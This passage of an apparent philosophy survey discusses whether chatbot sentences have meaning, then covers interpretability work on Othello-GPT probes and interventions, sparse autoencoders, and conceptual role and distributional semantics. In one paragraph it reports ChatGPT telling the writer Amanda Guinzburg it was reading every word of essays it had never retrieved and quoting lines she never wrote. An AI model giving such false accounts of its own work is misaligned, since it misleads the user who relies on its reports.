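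Their last case is "There is something in the boot." In British English the boot can be the luggage space of a car, but in Canadian English it is footwear, and they argue that Sita's intention determines which variety she is speaking. Her intention is not always enough, though. She could talk about a car this way in London, but not among Canadians in Toronto, because she would have no reason to expect them to understand her. This is consistent with the verdict about the bat, where she had no idea that her listeners would understand her differently.

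### From some words to all of them

These cases show at most that intentions resolve ambiguities. Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw on David Lewis's work on conventions to cover all of a chatbot's sentences. For Lewis, a language is a pairing of sentences with meanings, and the same marks could belong to infinitely many such pairings. A community uses one of them by convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people are truthful in a language if they utter a sentence only when they believe the claim it expresses in that language. They are trusting if they believe the claims that other people's sentences express in it. In a community that speaks the language, everyone is truthful and trusting in it and believes that the others are too, and this belief gives each of them a reason to continue being so.

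Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue that only the speaker's intention can tie a particular use of a string to one of the many possible conventions. On their view, the meaning of every word depends on intention, as it does with "boot", and a string with no intention behind it has no meaning.

Lewis's account makes the meanings of English sentences depend on the beliefs and expectations of English speakers as a population. It doesn't follow that each use of an English sentence depends on the attitudes of whoever or whatever produced it. The community could establish what "boot" means, and a system's output could be a use of that word because of something other than an intention, such as where the system got the word.

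### Why a model is supposed to fall short

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require speakers to have only implicit attitudes, so speakers don't have to think about conventions. For example, a speaker named Sita connects the word "bat" with two concepts, one for the animal and one for the equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to speak, that already counts as an implicit intention to talk about an animal.

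They give several reasons for thinking that models lack even this. The program that splits text into tokens does so by how often letters occur together, so the tokens often don't match meaningful units. "Bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket. The network handles only numbers, which could equally encode proteins or the brain activity of a fish. Training rewards models for predicting tokens, so if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about tokens. When Sita is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers facts about the subway and finds words for them. A model given the same question calculates which tokens are likely and picks one partly at random.

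Deference can't fill the gap, in their view, because it depends on the same attitudes. Someone who learns the name "Peano" from a web page acquires a concept by reading it, and she defers to the page's author because that concept leads her to use the name. If she later called an aardvark "Peano", she would need a second concept. Millière and Buckner point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that Putnam also expected speakers to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as other users of a word.

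Hattiangadi and Schoubye also doubt that a bare causal link could replace deference. Millions of people are named Muhammad. If a causal link were enough, and a model had one vector for the name, with a famous boxer as the main source of the information associated with it, then the model would refer to the boxer even when reporting some other Muhammad's credit score.

### Learning from meaningless strings

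People plainly learn things from chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with what they call ersatz meaning, which readers attribute to a string by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. If Sita saw an ant's trail that spelled out a sentence about a bat, she would automatically read it as English, though she would agree when pressed that the trail means nothing. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because that reading is relevant and more likely to be informative. Someone who took it to mean sports equipment would have chosen a less useful pretence but would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood the answer.

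This is a plausible account of how a meaningless string could be useful, but it makes fact-checking awkward, as Baggio and Murphy's view did. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) discuss the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays, but it praised them, assured her that it was reading every word and quoted lines she had never written. The obvious criticism is that its assurances were false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say only that the assurances would have been false if a competent speaker had produced them. That position is coherent, but it turns all fact-checking of chatbots into pretence, so we should want strong support for both premises before accepting it.

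### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić accept that models probably lack communicative intentions, but they deny that sentences need such intentions to be meaningful. Suppose someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by a slip of the tongue says that rats do. The sentence is false, and would lose the speaker a point in a quiz, because "rats" keeps its usual meaning even though the speaker never intended to use the word.

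On their account, an unconscious process that psychologists call lexical selection determines which word someone has used. One item in the speaker's mental store of words becomes active enough to control what the speaker says. The word's meaning comes from conventions and from its history. "Racket", for example, is two words. The one for sports equipment came from Arabic through French, while the one for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound.

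Stone and Stojnić's account also handles a case that seems to favour intentions. Green proposes that sensitivity to grammar is enough for using words meaningfully. Koch objects that a competent speaker could cough and make a noise just like "go" without saying "go", and concludes that uttering a word requires an intention to produce a word of the language. But the cough involved no lexical selection either, so Stone and Stojnić can agree that the speaker said nothing.

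Sita's mistake about the bat doesn't favour intentions over selection, because she both intended and selected the word for the animal. In a slip of the tongue, the speaker intends one word but selects another, and we judge that she used the one she selected. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that their implicit intentions are just connections between internal representations and speech, which is not very different from lexical selection. But then their first premise requires only an internal state that determines which word is in use.

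In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp takes from Kaplan a distinction between two ways words can get meaning: from the beliefs and intentions of the person who produces them, or from the language they belong to. Pepp holds that human speech has both kinds of meaning and that models' output has only the second. If so, a chatbot's sentence really does differ from a person's, but the meaning of the chatbot's sentence is not an illusion.

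### Can context choose the reading?

Stone and Stojnić think that conventions settle much of what people usually credit to intentions. They describe a doctor who wants Mary to have her medication at six. He points at Room 9, not knowing that Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, looks at a watch that stopped an hour ago, at four o'clock, and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." If the nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions. An intentionalist can reply that the doctor also intended to refer to whoever was in the room he was pointing at, so his intentions support the nurse's reading too.

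Their evidence about grammar is harder to explain away. The linguist Andrew Kehler gives the example "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." It would make good sense for "her" to be Thatcher, yet people hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", even if the speaker explains that Thatcher was meant. When two clauses draw a parallel like this, a pronoun in the object position has to refer to the object of the first clause.

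Such rules limit what an intention can do, but they often leave more than one reading open. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if the second clause reports a result of the first, and to Stanley if it describes something similar. Stone and Stojnić treat these as two structures, each of which fixes the pronoun. Something still has to determine which structure is in use, as with the two bats. Often the surrounding text could do this. If a model has just described Sita's poor eyesight, that favours the reading on which she is the one wearing glasses.

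Sometimes nothing settles which reading of a sentence is correct, but that doesn't make the sentence meaningless. If neither woman was wearing red glasses, the sentence about them is false on every reading, and it's hard to see why the lack of a settled reading should stop it from being false. To conclude that such a sentence is meaningless, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to rely on their general claim that without an intention, nothing rules out any interpretation.

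### Two senses of "bat" inside a model

The claim that "bat" always gets the same vector is true only of the first step in a model's calculation, before attention brings in the context. Stone and Stojnić explain how training separates the two senses of "racket". The word sometimes appears near words like "tennis" and "serve" and sometimes near "din" and "banging", and the model predicts these neighbours better if its vectors for the two groups move apart. They cite studies of BERT, a language model from 2018, as evidence that models separate the senses of words. BERT was built to fill gaps in text rather than to write it, so these studies are better evidence of how a model processes an ambiguous word than of how it produces one.

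The other reasons for denying implicit attitudes are also weaker than they look. A network that receives fragments of words can recover the words, much as a listener works out whether a stream of sound contains "I want a racket" or "I want to rack it". The fact that a network handles only numbers doesn't show that it lacks intentions, just as describing Sita's brain entirely in terms of firing neurons wouldn't show that she has none. Random choice among tokens can make a model's answers inconsistent, which is a reason to doubt that it has settled beliefs. But a person who tosses a coin to decide between "yes" and "no" still gives an answer that is true or false.

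Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can infer what a text's author was probably trying to communicate, and that the resulting representation influences what the model writes next, much as an intention influences a person's words. Representing someone's intention isn't the same as having one, and whether models have their own intentions depends on theories of belief and desire that a later section discusses. But a model may not need a full intention to choose between words. If an internal state separates the animal word from the equipment word and the model continues accordingly, that state plays the same role as Sita's implicit intention. A state that separates one Muhammad from another would likewise keep the credit report from being about the boxer.

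Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that a set of vectors has endless possible interpretations. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs as a model trained on English. They use this against Lederman and Mahowald's comparison between models and photocopiers, arguing that a model responds to statistics and not to whether its text is intelligible. But a photocopier would also treat a page of English* the same way as a page of English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies normally keep the meaning of the original. If a word's meaning comes from its source, the model's internal state only has to determine which source the word continues, though new sentences still need a separate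 explanation.

### The intentions of developers and users

Perhaps the intentions can belong to the model's designers. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Samuel Wheeler describes sharing an email account with his son, also called Samuel. When their bank's computer sends a "Message for SAMUEL", the name refers to one of them, although no employee has either man in mind. Similarly, a thermostat that displays the right temperature displays a truth, because people designed it to do so. Wheeler argues that ChatGPT's sentences can likewise be true or false because its makers designed it to give true and relevant answers.

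Stone and Stojnić reply that chatbots differ from older software. Engineers who write a program that turns weather data into forecasts decide which words will express which data, but nobody at OpenAI decided what "those pieces" would refer to in Guinzburg's conversation. This is a good objection to relying on design intentions for everything, but those intentions may still explain why a model's output counts as English and not English*. Stone and Stojnić's own analogy suggests this. They say a chess program makes chess moves without intentionally following the rules, but one reason its outputs are chess moves is that people built it to play chess.

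Users can supply more specific intentions. As Leighton notes, someone who asks a model to draft an email already has something to communicate, and a user who reads the draft and sends it can mean what it says. Users can't supply the intention when they ask a question whose answer they don't know. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia can't provide the intention to say that it is Canberra.

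### Does the answer depend on the theory?

Leighton thinks that most parties to the debate agree about what models do and disagree about what meaning requires. If a user asks what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Eiffel Tower and explains that they meant Paris, Texas, a chatbot will apologise and describe the Texan town. It preserves many of the inferences that competent speakers would draw, and it responds to correction. Leighton thinks that whether its sentences are also about the world depends on the framework. Griceans, for example, will require communicative intentions, while others will require causal links to the things described. Leighton recommends asking in what sense models take part in language, instead of making any one of these requirements a condition for taking part. Leighton answers that models are sensitive to the norms of language but not responsible to them,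 because they don't treat what they have said as a commitment they have to defend or withdraw.

Leighton is right that Grice's full analysis would exclude too much. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates something without any nested intentions. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes, which a two-year-old presumably has, so the example does not count against their argument. They also support their first premise with judgements about cases, so it is not just a definition that a rival framework can reject. However, other cases, such as slips of the tongue, count against the premise.

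### If the sentences meant nothing

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has no literal meaning when a chatbot produces it. This would not by itself show that the activations behind the sentence lack content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think words need intentions because words are arbitrary marks that could have followed any convention. Cells in the visual system that respond to edges don't follow a convention, and they can represent edges without anyone intending anything.

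Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that models store no information about things like train routes. They use this claim to support their second premise. It does not follow from their conclusion, and whether it is true depends on what is inside the models. If researchers found activations in a model that represented bats or train routes, and showed that these activations produced the model's answers, the model would come close to having implicit intentions by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition.

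## How can anyone tell what an internal state represents?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that models store no information about train routes can be tested, but not just by looking at a model's activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, have three main tools for this. They train small classifiers to read properties off activations, change activations to see how the output changes, and train a second network to break activations down into simpler parts.

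To treat the results as evidence about content, we need some idea of what it takes for an activation to represent something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and explains how to test for them in a language model. She divides the network in two at some layer. The upstream part turns an input *s* into an activation vector *h*(*s*), and the downstream part turns *h*(*s*) into an output. The activations represent a property *Z* of the inputs if

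1. they carry information about *Z* (information),
2. the system uses that information to perform its task (use), and
3. an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent *Z* for some input (misrepresentation).

Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests it does so because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. For this explanation to be right, an internal state of BERT has to carry information about parts of speech, the rest of the network has to use that information, and the state has to misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb. Harding offers these three conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete theory.

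### A model trained on lists of moves

The best-known test case is a small transformer called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show each disc's current colour.

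In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model to predict the next move from the moves so far. It had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and it never received the rules or a picture of the board. Nothing in the tokens indicated that B4 and C4 are neighbouring squares. One version learned from about 140,000 championship games, and another from 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves.

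The version trained on synthetic games gave an illegal move as its top prediction only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the model had just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that open with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. So the model hadn't just memorised games, but its good predictions don't show that it represents a board.

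### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. They give it many activations together with the correct answers, and then test it on activations it hasn't seen. The simplest kind is linear. For one square on the Othello board, it computes

*p*(*x*) = softmax(*Wx*),

where *x* is the activation vector, which has 512 numbers in Othello-GPT, and *W* is a table of weights that the probe learns. The result is a probability for each of three answers: black, white or empty.

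Li and colleagues' linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% or so for linear probes on a network with random weights. With an extra layer, which lets a probe compute more complicated functions, the error rate fell to 1.7% on the trained network but was still about 26% on the random one.

A successful probe shows that Harding's information condition holds. The information that activations *h* carry about a property *Z* is

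*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty. If the loss is low, the activations must carry a good deal of information about the property.

This is a weak condition, though. The moves and the rules together determine the board, so even a written list of moves carries complete information about it. A powerful enough probe could extract a record of the moves from the activations and work out the board from that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises this worry about Li and colleagues' more complicated probes. Li and colleagues' comparison with the random network only partly answers it, because a trained network might preserve the moves in a form that is easier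 for a probe to use.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) gave a better answer in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for linear probes that used the labels "black" and "white" instead. A linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it can do little of the computation needed to work out the board.

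The difference between the labels matters because the players alternate. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a probe for colour has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't do that. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, which move information between tokens in a transformer, attended only to one player's moves, switching between odd and even moves as the turn changed. This supports describing the model's states in terms of ownership. But a suitable probe can also recover colour, so a probe's success doesn't by itself show which description gives the content.

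### Changing the board inside the model

An intervention can test whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. Suppose a probe reads square E6 as white. Li and colleagues changed the activation in small steps until the probe read it as black:

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′) / ∂*x*.

Here *B*′ is the altered board, *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from *B*′, and α sets the size of each step. They repeated this at several layers, because otherwise information they had not changed would partly restore the original board.

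If the model uses the board, its predictions should now be legal on the altered board. In each of 1,000 test cases, Li and colleagues took as many of the model's top predictions as the altered board had legal moves, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The average was 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. They also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, and the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59 for unchanged predictions. The model can't have learned what usually follows such a position, so memory of similar games doesn't explain this result.

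Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations. The model averaged 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc, compared with about 2.7 without the intervention. This is strong evidence for Harding's use condition.

Harding's own test is stricter. It requires an intervention that reduces the information about one property, however the downstream network might plausibly read it, while leaving information about other properties alone. The output should also get worse in the expected way. If we remove the information about whether a subject is singular, a model should choose between "is" and "are" less accurately, but it should not switch to "was". These requirements are hard to meet because one activation can carry information about many properties. Some popular methods erase everything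 a linear probe could use to detect a property, which can also damage other information. Another method replaces an activation with one from a different sentence, but researchers then have to assume that the replacement represents its own sentence correctly.

The Othello interventions did not control for every other property, but the new predictions fit the altered boards so closely that the interventions probably didn't disrupt much else.

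### Can Othello-GPT be wrong about the board?

After an intervention, the model predicts moves that suit a different board from the one in the game, which seems like misrepresentation. Harding's test for misrepresentation starts instead with a case in which the model makes a mistake. Researchers correct the activation to fit the facts and see whether the output improves.

Some of Othello-GPT's mistakes could be used to test whether it misrepresents the board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the probability the model assigns to illegal moves rises during a game, reaching about 7% by move 58. If probes decoded the wrong board from the model's internal state just before it predicted an illegal move, and correcting that state made the prediction legal, that would be good evidence that the model had misrepresented the board.

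Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects Harding's misrepresentation condition because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success at a particular task. Navigators, for example, can steer well by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth. Correcting an inaccurate representation therefore might not improve performance. This seems to be a good criticism of Harding's test, but a less convincing reason to drop the requirement that error be possible. Without that requirement, it's hard to distinguish a state that represents flies, and is wrong when a bee triggers it, from a state that flies and bees both merely cause.

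Yetman also objects that Harding's conditions depend on the task, so a state might represent something in one task and not in another. This makes claims about representation less general and, in Yetman's view, less useful as explanations. Harding accepts this dependence because she wants a test researchers can use without first solving the grounding problem.

### How much of a board is there?

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) bears on this disagreement because it tested whether Othello models rely on the board in new tasks. It reports that the models make legal moves nearly 100% of the time but didn't generalise according to the board when researchers trained them a little further on small sets of random outputs. If they had, they would have tended to treat different lists of moves alike when these led to the same position. A board representation could therefore be real but useful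 only for the task that produced it. Harding's account can easily accommodate this, whereas a more general account has to explain why the model doesn't use the representation elsewhere.

Training data also makes a difference. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier finding by Keyon Vafa's group about a model trained on championship games. The model would predict a certain move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. The model trained on random games did not have these problems. Two networks' success at predicting moves in ordinary games is therefore poor evidence that they represent the board in the same way.

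Even the model trained on random games doesn't always depend on a complete internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it had often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where all 64 squares could be read correctly. Few squares are empty late in the game, so simpler rules may be enough. Yet changing the internal board still changed the predictions in these positions, with only 0.112 errors on average. The model seems to use the board alongside other methods, which is compatible with representing it.

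Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, worried that probes can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how information about the whole board fits together. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on the full synthetic dataset, all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time, but about 3% to 6% of the time when they had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard also tried to align one model's activations with another's, and they report up to 99% matching accuracy without paired training examples. This agreement between models makes it less likely that the apparent board representation is a by-product of one probing method, but it doesn't settle what the shared structure represents, because all the models learned from the same kind of data.

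### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that breaks activations down into parts without being told what the parts should be. It approximates each activation vector *x* as a weighted sum of directions,

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where each *d* is a direction that the SAE has learned and each *f* is a number that it computes for the current input. Training minimises

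‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … + |*f*ₙ|).

The first term penalises the SAE for failing to reconstruct the activation. The second penalises it for using too many directions at once, and λ sets the weight of this second penalty. Researchers hope that each direction, which they call a feature, will then correspond to something a person can recognise.

SAEs usually have many more features than the activation has numbers, because a network may be able to store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This hypothesis is called superposition. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe how Anthropic applied the method to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, with labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "code error" and "sycophantic praise". Anthropic thought even this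 set was far from complete, but nobody has said precisely what would make a set complete.

There are too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers give a second language model samples of text that activate a feature and ask it to describe the feature. The second model then uses that description to predict how active the feature will be on other samples, and researchers score the description by how well the predictions match the feature's actual activity. The score depends only on which texts activate the feature, so it doesn't measure how the feature affects the original model's output.

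Researchers test what a feature represents by artificially increasing its activity, which they call steering. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, Claude 3 Sonnet originally said to walk. When Anthropic's researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its highest normal value, the answer became "Walk across the bridge".

Researchers can sometimes find units with clear roles without SAEs. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activity from the board state using short decision trees (series of yes-or-no conditions). In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Some of these neurons responded when a particular diagonal pattern made a move legal.

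Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons associated with a given pattern. For squares outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move that the pattern made legal fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in 0.76% of cases. The neurons' effects are therefore fairly specific, but the move usually kept much more of its probability, so other parts of the network must contribute.

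### Coffee, coffins and random seeds

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results using publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1. They could extract features and steer the model with them, but steering was fragile, and its effects depended on the layer, the context and how strongly they increased the feature. They also had trouble telling apart features with similar themes, and the feature in their title, supposedly for coffee, activated on coffins.

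An automatically generated label can easily leave out some of what activates a feature. If most of the sampled texts that activate it mention coffee, "coffee" will summarize the samples well even if the feature also responds to other things. A better label might include those other things, but we would still need a reason to think that the feature represents everything that activates it. If it did, it could never misrepresent anything, because whatever activated it would be part of what it represents.

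The features themselves also depend on the method. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses feature splitting, in which an SAE with different settings divides what looked like one feature into several narrower ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that individual features can change when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random starting point. The larger subspaces that the features occupy (sets of directions taken together) are more stable.

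Williams and colleagues question the assumption that there must be one correct way to divide up a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating only one of these as real, and different divisions of a network might similarly suit different purposes. This is a good reason not to reject features just because they come in several sizes, but it offers less support for features that change with the random seed. If "the coffee feature" appears in one run and not in the next, an explanation that depends on that feature may reflect the SAE more than the model. The stable subspace would be a better candidate for the vehicle.

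### What an intervention can establish

Hu and colleagues distinguish information that researchers can decode from information that a system uses. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the viewer's visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the viewer will categorise the object. In Othello-GPT, Cao and colleagues used linear probes to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and also found traces of rule violations in how far activations shifted between consecutive moves. A score based on these shifts ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, or 75% when they used a sparse autoencoder, compared with 50% by chance. They didn't test whether changing these activations affects the model's predictions, so the results are evidence that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

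An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Temporarily silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the region. The temporary effect seems to come partly from disrupting other regions that normally receive its signals, so a large effect doesn't prove that a component performs the task. A small effect doesn't prove that an attention head in a language model is irrelevant either, because later components sometimes compensate when the head is switched off.

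Hu and colleagues recommend starting with a specific hypothesis about a component's role and working out what should change, where, and what should stay the same. By this standard, the Othello interventions are much better evidence than the grocery store example. Changing the owner of one disc leads to an exact prediction about which moves should become legal, and Li and colleagues tested this on thousands of positions. But we would expect increasing the "transit infrastructure" feature to make the model mention a bridge whether the feature represents bridges, transport or cities, or just makes certain words more likely.

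### The two meanings of "feature"

Williams and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside a network, such as a neuron or a direction (the vehicle), and for something outside it, such as the Golden Gate Bridge (the content). A phrase like "the coffee feature" makes it easy to confuse the two and assume that finding and labeling a direction settles what it represents.

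If the coffee feature's content is coffee, it misrepresents coffins and the label is right. If its content is broader, such as words that begin with "coff", it is correct in both cases and the label is wrong. We can't use more data about when the feature activates to choose between these descriptions unless we already know which activations count as errors. Harding acknowledges that her conditions don't fully determine content either. She allows that there may be no fact about which of two properties a state represents if they are so closely correlated that researchers can't change the information about one without changing the other.

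Othello-GPT raises this problem even though the experiments on it are unusually good. The rules and the moves so far determine who owns each disc. So whenever the disc on E6 belongs to the player whose turn it is, the list of moves also has some complicated property that guarantees this. A program generated the 20 million synthetic games by choosing legal moves, without a physical board. The model's "mine" direction may represent the state of a square or a property of the list.

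The boards that no legal game could reach may not favour the first answer, even though no list of legal moves corresponds to them. Each square's activation could represent a different property of the list, and the intervention could combine properties that no single list has. Probes and interventions make the "mine" direction an excellent candidate for a vehicle, and researchers can use SAEs to find candidates that nobody thought to look for. To say what any of them represents, we also need a theory of content, which might appeal to the vehicle's causes, its effects on behaviour, its training history or its relations to other internal states.

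## Can relations among internal states give them content?

The experiments on Othello-GPT identified a vehicle but did not establish what it represents. One way to settle that is to look at the state's relations to the system's other states, much as a chess piece is a bishop because of how it moves among the other pieces, whatever it looks like. This approach suits language models because relations among words are what a model can most plausibly learn from text.

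### Meaning as a role in thought

Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, describes a theory on which the meaning of a representation is its role in perception, thought and decision-making. This role includes what a state would cause in other circumstances as well as what it actually causes. Students of Newtonian mechanics, for example, learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by using them to solve problems. They can't learn them from definitions that avoid the whole family of terms. The theory fits "and" especially well. A symbol means "and" for someone who readily infers "*p* and *q*" from *p* and *q* taken separately, and infers each from "*p* and *q*".

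Gilbert Harman's *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics* (1987) treats calculation, not communication, as the basic use of symbols. The numerals mean something to a person adding up a column of figures, even though that person isn't telling anyone anything. If Harman is right, a state can have content without any intention to communicate. He also held that a concept's role includes its relations to things in the world. The concept of green, for instance, has a role in seeing green things as well as in inferring that a fruit is unripe. Other versions of conceptual role semantics count only what happens inside the system.

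A state's role includes the mistakes people make with it, so the theory has its own form of the frog's problem. Block discusses Kripke's example of someone who says that 57 + 65 is 5. This person may have added wrongly, or may have correctly calculated a different function that matches addition except for these two numbers. We could look at how the person would correct the answer, but someone who meant the other function might make the same corrections. Block calls the approach a framework for a theory and not yet a theory, partly because its supporters disagree about which parts of a role count.

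### Postage stamps and colours

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that models already have some meaning of this kind. Their main example is "postage stamp". Stamps could be made of glass, be too small to see or exist only online, and nobody who knows the term has considered all the possibilities. Roughly, something is a stamp if people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. A model that connects stamps with payment, letters and delivery therefore has part of the concept. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, so the octopus lacks some of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, but has other parts.

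They think text can reveal these roles because people's concepts produced the text, just as a scientist can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. In some of the studies they cite, researchers aligned the word vectors of two languages well enough to translate between them, without starting from any matched words. In others, models trained on text recovered much of how colours relate to each other.

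Much of this evidence is about similarity, however, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that conceptual role semantics traditionally also requires sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine. "Hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences but support opposite conclusions. Piantadosi and Hill's examples of models solving reasoning problems are better evidence, and models have become much better at such problems since 2022. It is now hard to deny that models capture many of the relations the theory requires, though this does not settle whether such relations are enough for content.

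### Words and the company they keep

*Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) uses a toy example to show how text can relate words to each other. Each number is how often the word on the left appears near the word at the top.

| | "paws" | "bark" | "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |

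Each row is a vector that represents a word, or a word embedding. A common measure of how similar two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It comes to 0.61 for "dog" and "cat" but only 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". Word2vec, a small neural network from 2013, learns its embeddings by predicting a missing word from the words around it, and typically uses about 300 numbers for each word.

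Researchers found that if they took the Word2vec vector for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman", the result was very close to the vector for "queen". Imagine embeddings with just two numbers, one for royalty and one for gender, so that "king" is (1, 1), "man" is (0, 1), "woman" is (0, −1) and "queen" is (1, −1). Then

(1, 1) − (0, 1) + (0, −1) = (1, −1).

In real embeddings, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", although the dimensions aren't labelled like these.

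In a model built from twentieth-century novels, Grindrod and colleagues found that "shirt" minus "arms" plus "legs" gave "trousers", and that "guitar" minus "briefcase" plus "desk" gave "piano". But a few successes don't show how often this arithmetic works. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) cites experiments in which it was less accurate for models whose vectors change with context, as a transformer's do. Even when the arithmetic works, it relates four vectors to each other without connecting any of them to things in the world, such as trousers or pianos.

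### Can two systems mean the same thing?

Holism about meaning is the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to many or all other words in the language. Grindrod and colleagues argue that language models embody this view, because even a transformer starts with embeddings that reflect how words are distributed and then adjusts them to the context. They acknowledge that similar meanings might explain why words appear in similar contexts, rather than the reverse.

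Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that holism makes meaning too unstable for communication. No two people have the same vocabulary, so if every relation matters, no two people mean the same thing by any word. Holists can answer that similar meanings are enough. But Fodor and Lepore replied that any two things are similar in some respect, and that distance in a vector space depends on which dimensions the space has. A distance within one person's space also doesn't measure how close that person's word is to someone else's.

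Grindrod and colleagues reply that only a word's neighbours matter, not its coordinates. We can compare two spaces with different dimensions by checking whether a word has the same nearest neighbours in both. They tested this by building a model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, about 522,000 words long, and then adding a Hemingway story of under 1,500 words. Stein uses "glass" only twice, and Hemingway uses it five times, in a café. Adding the story changed the closest neighbours of "glass" from "chandeliers" and "prisms" to "saucer" and "waiter". But "know", which Stein uses 1,405 times, kept the same nine closest neighbours in the same order, although every similarity score changed slightly. A larger test, which added a philosophy encyclopedia to a sample of Wikipedia, produced a similar contrast between "atomism" and "can".

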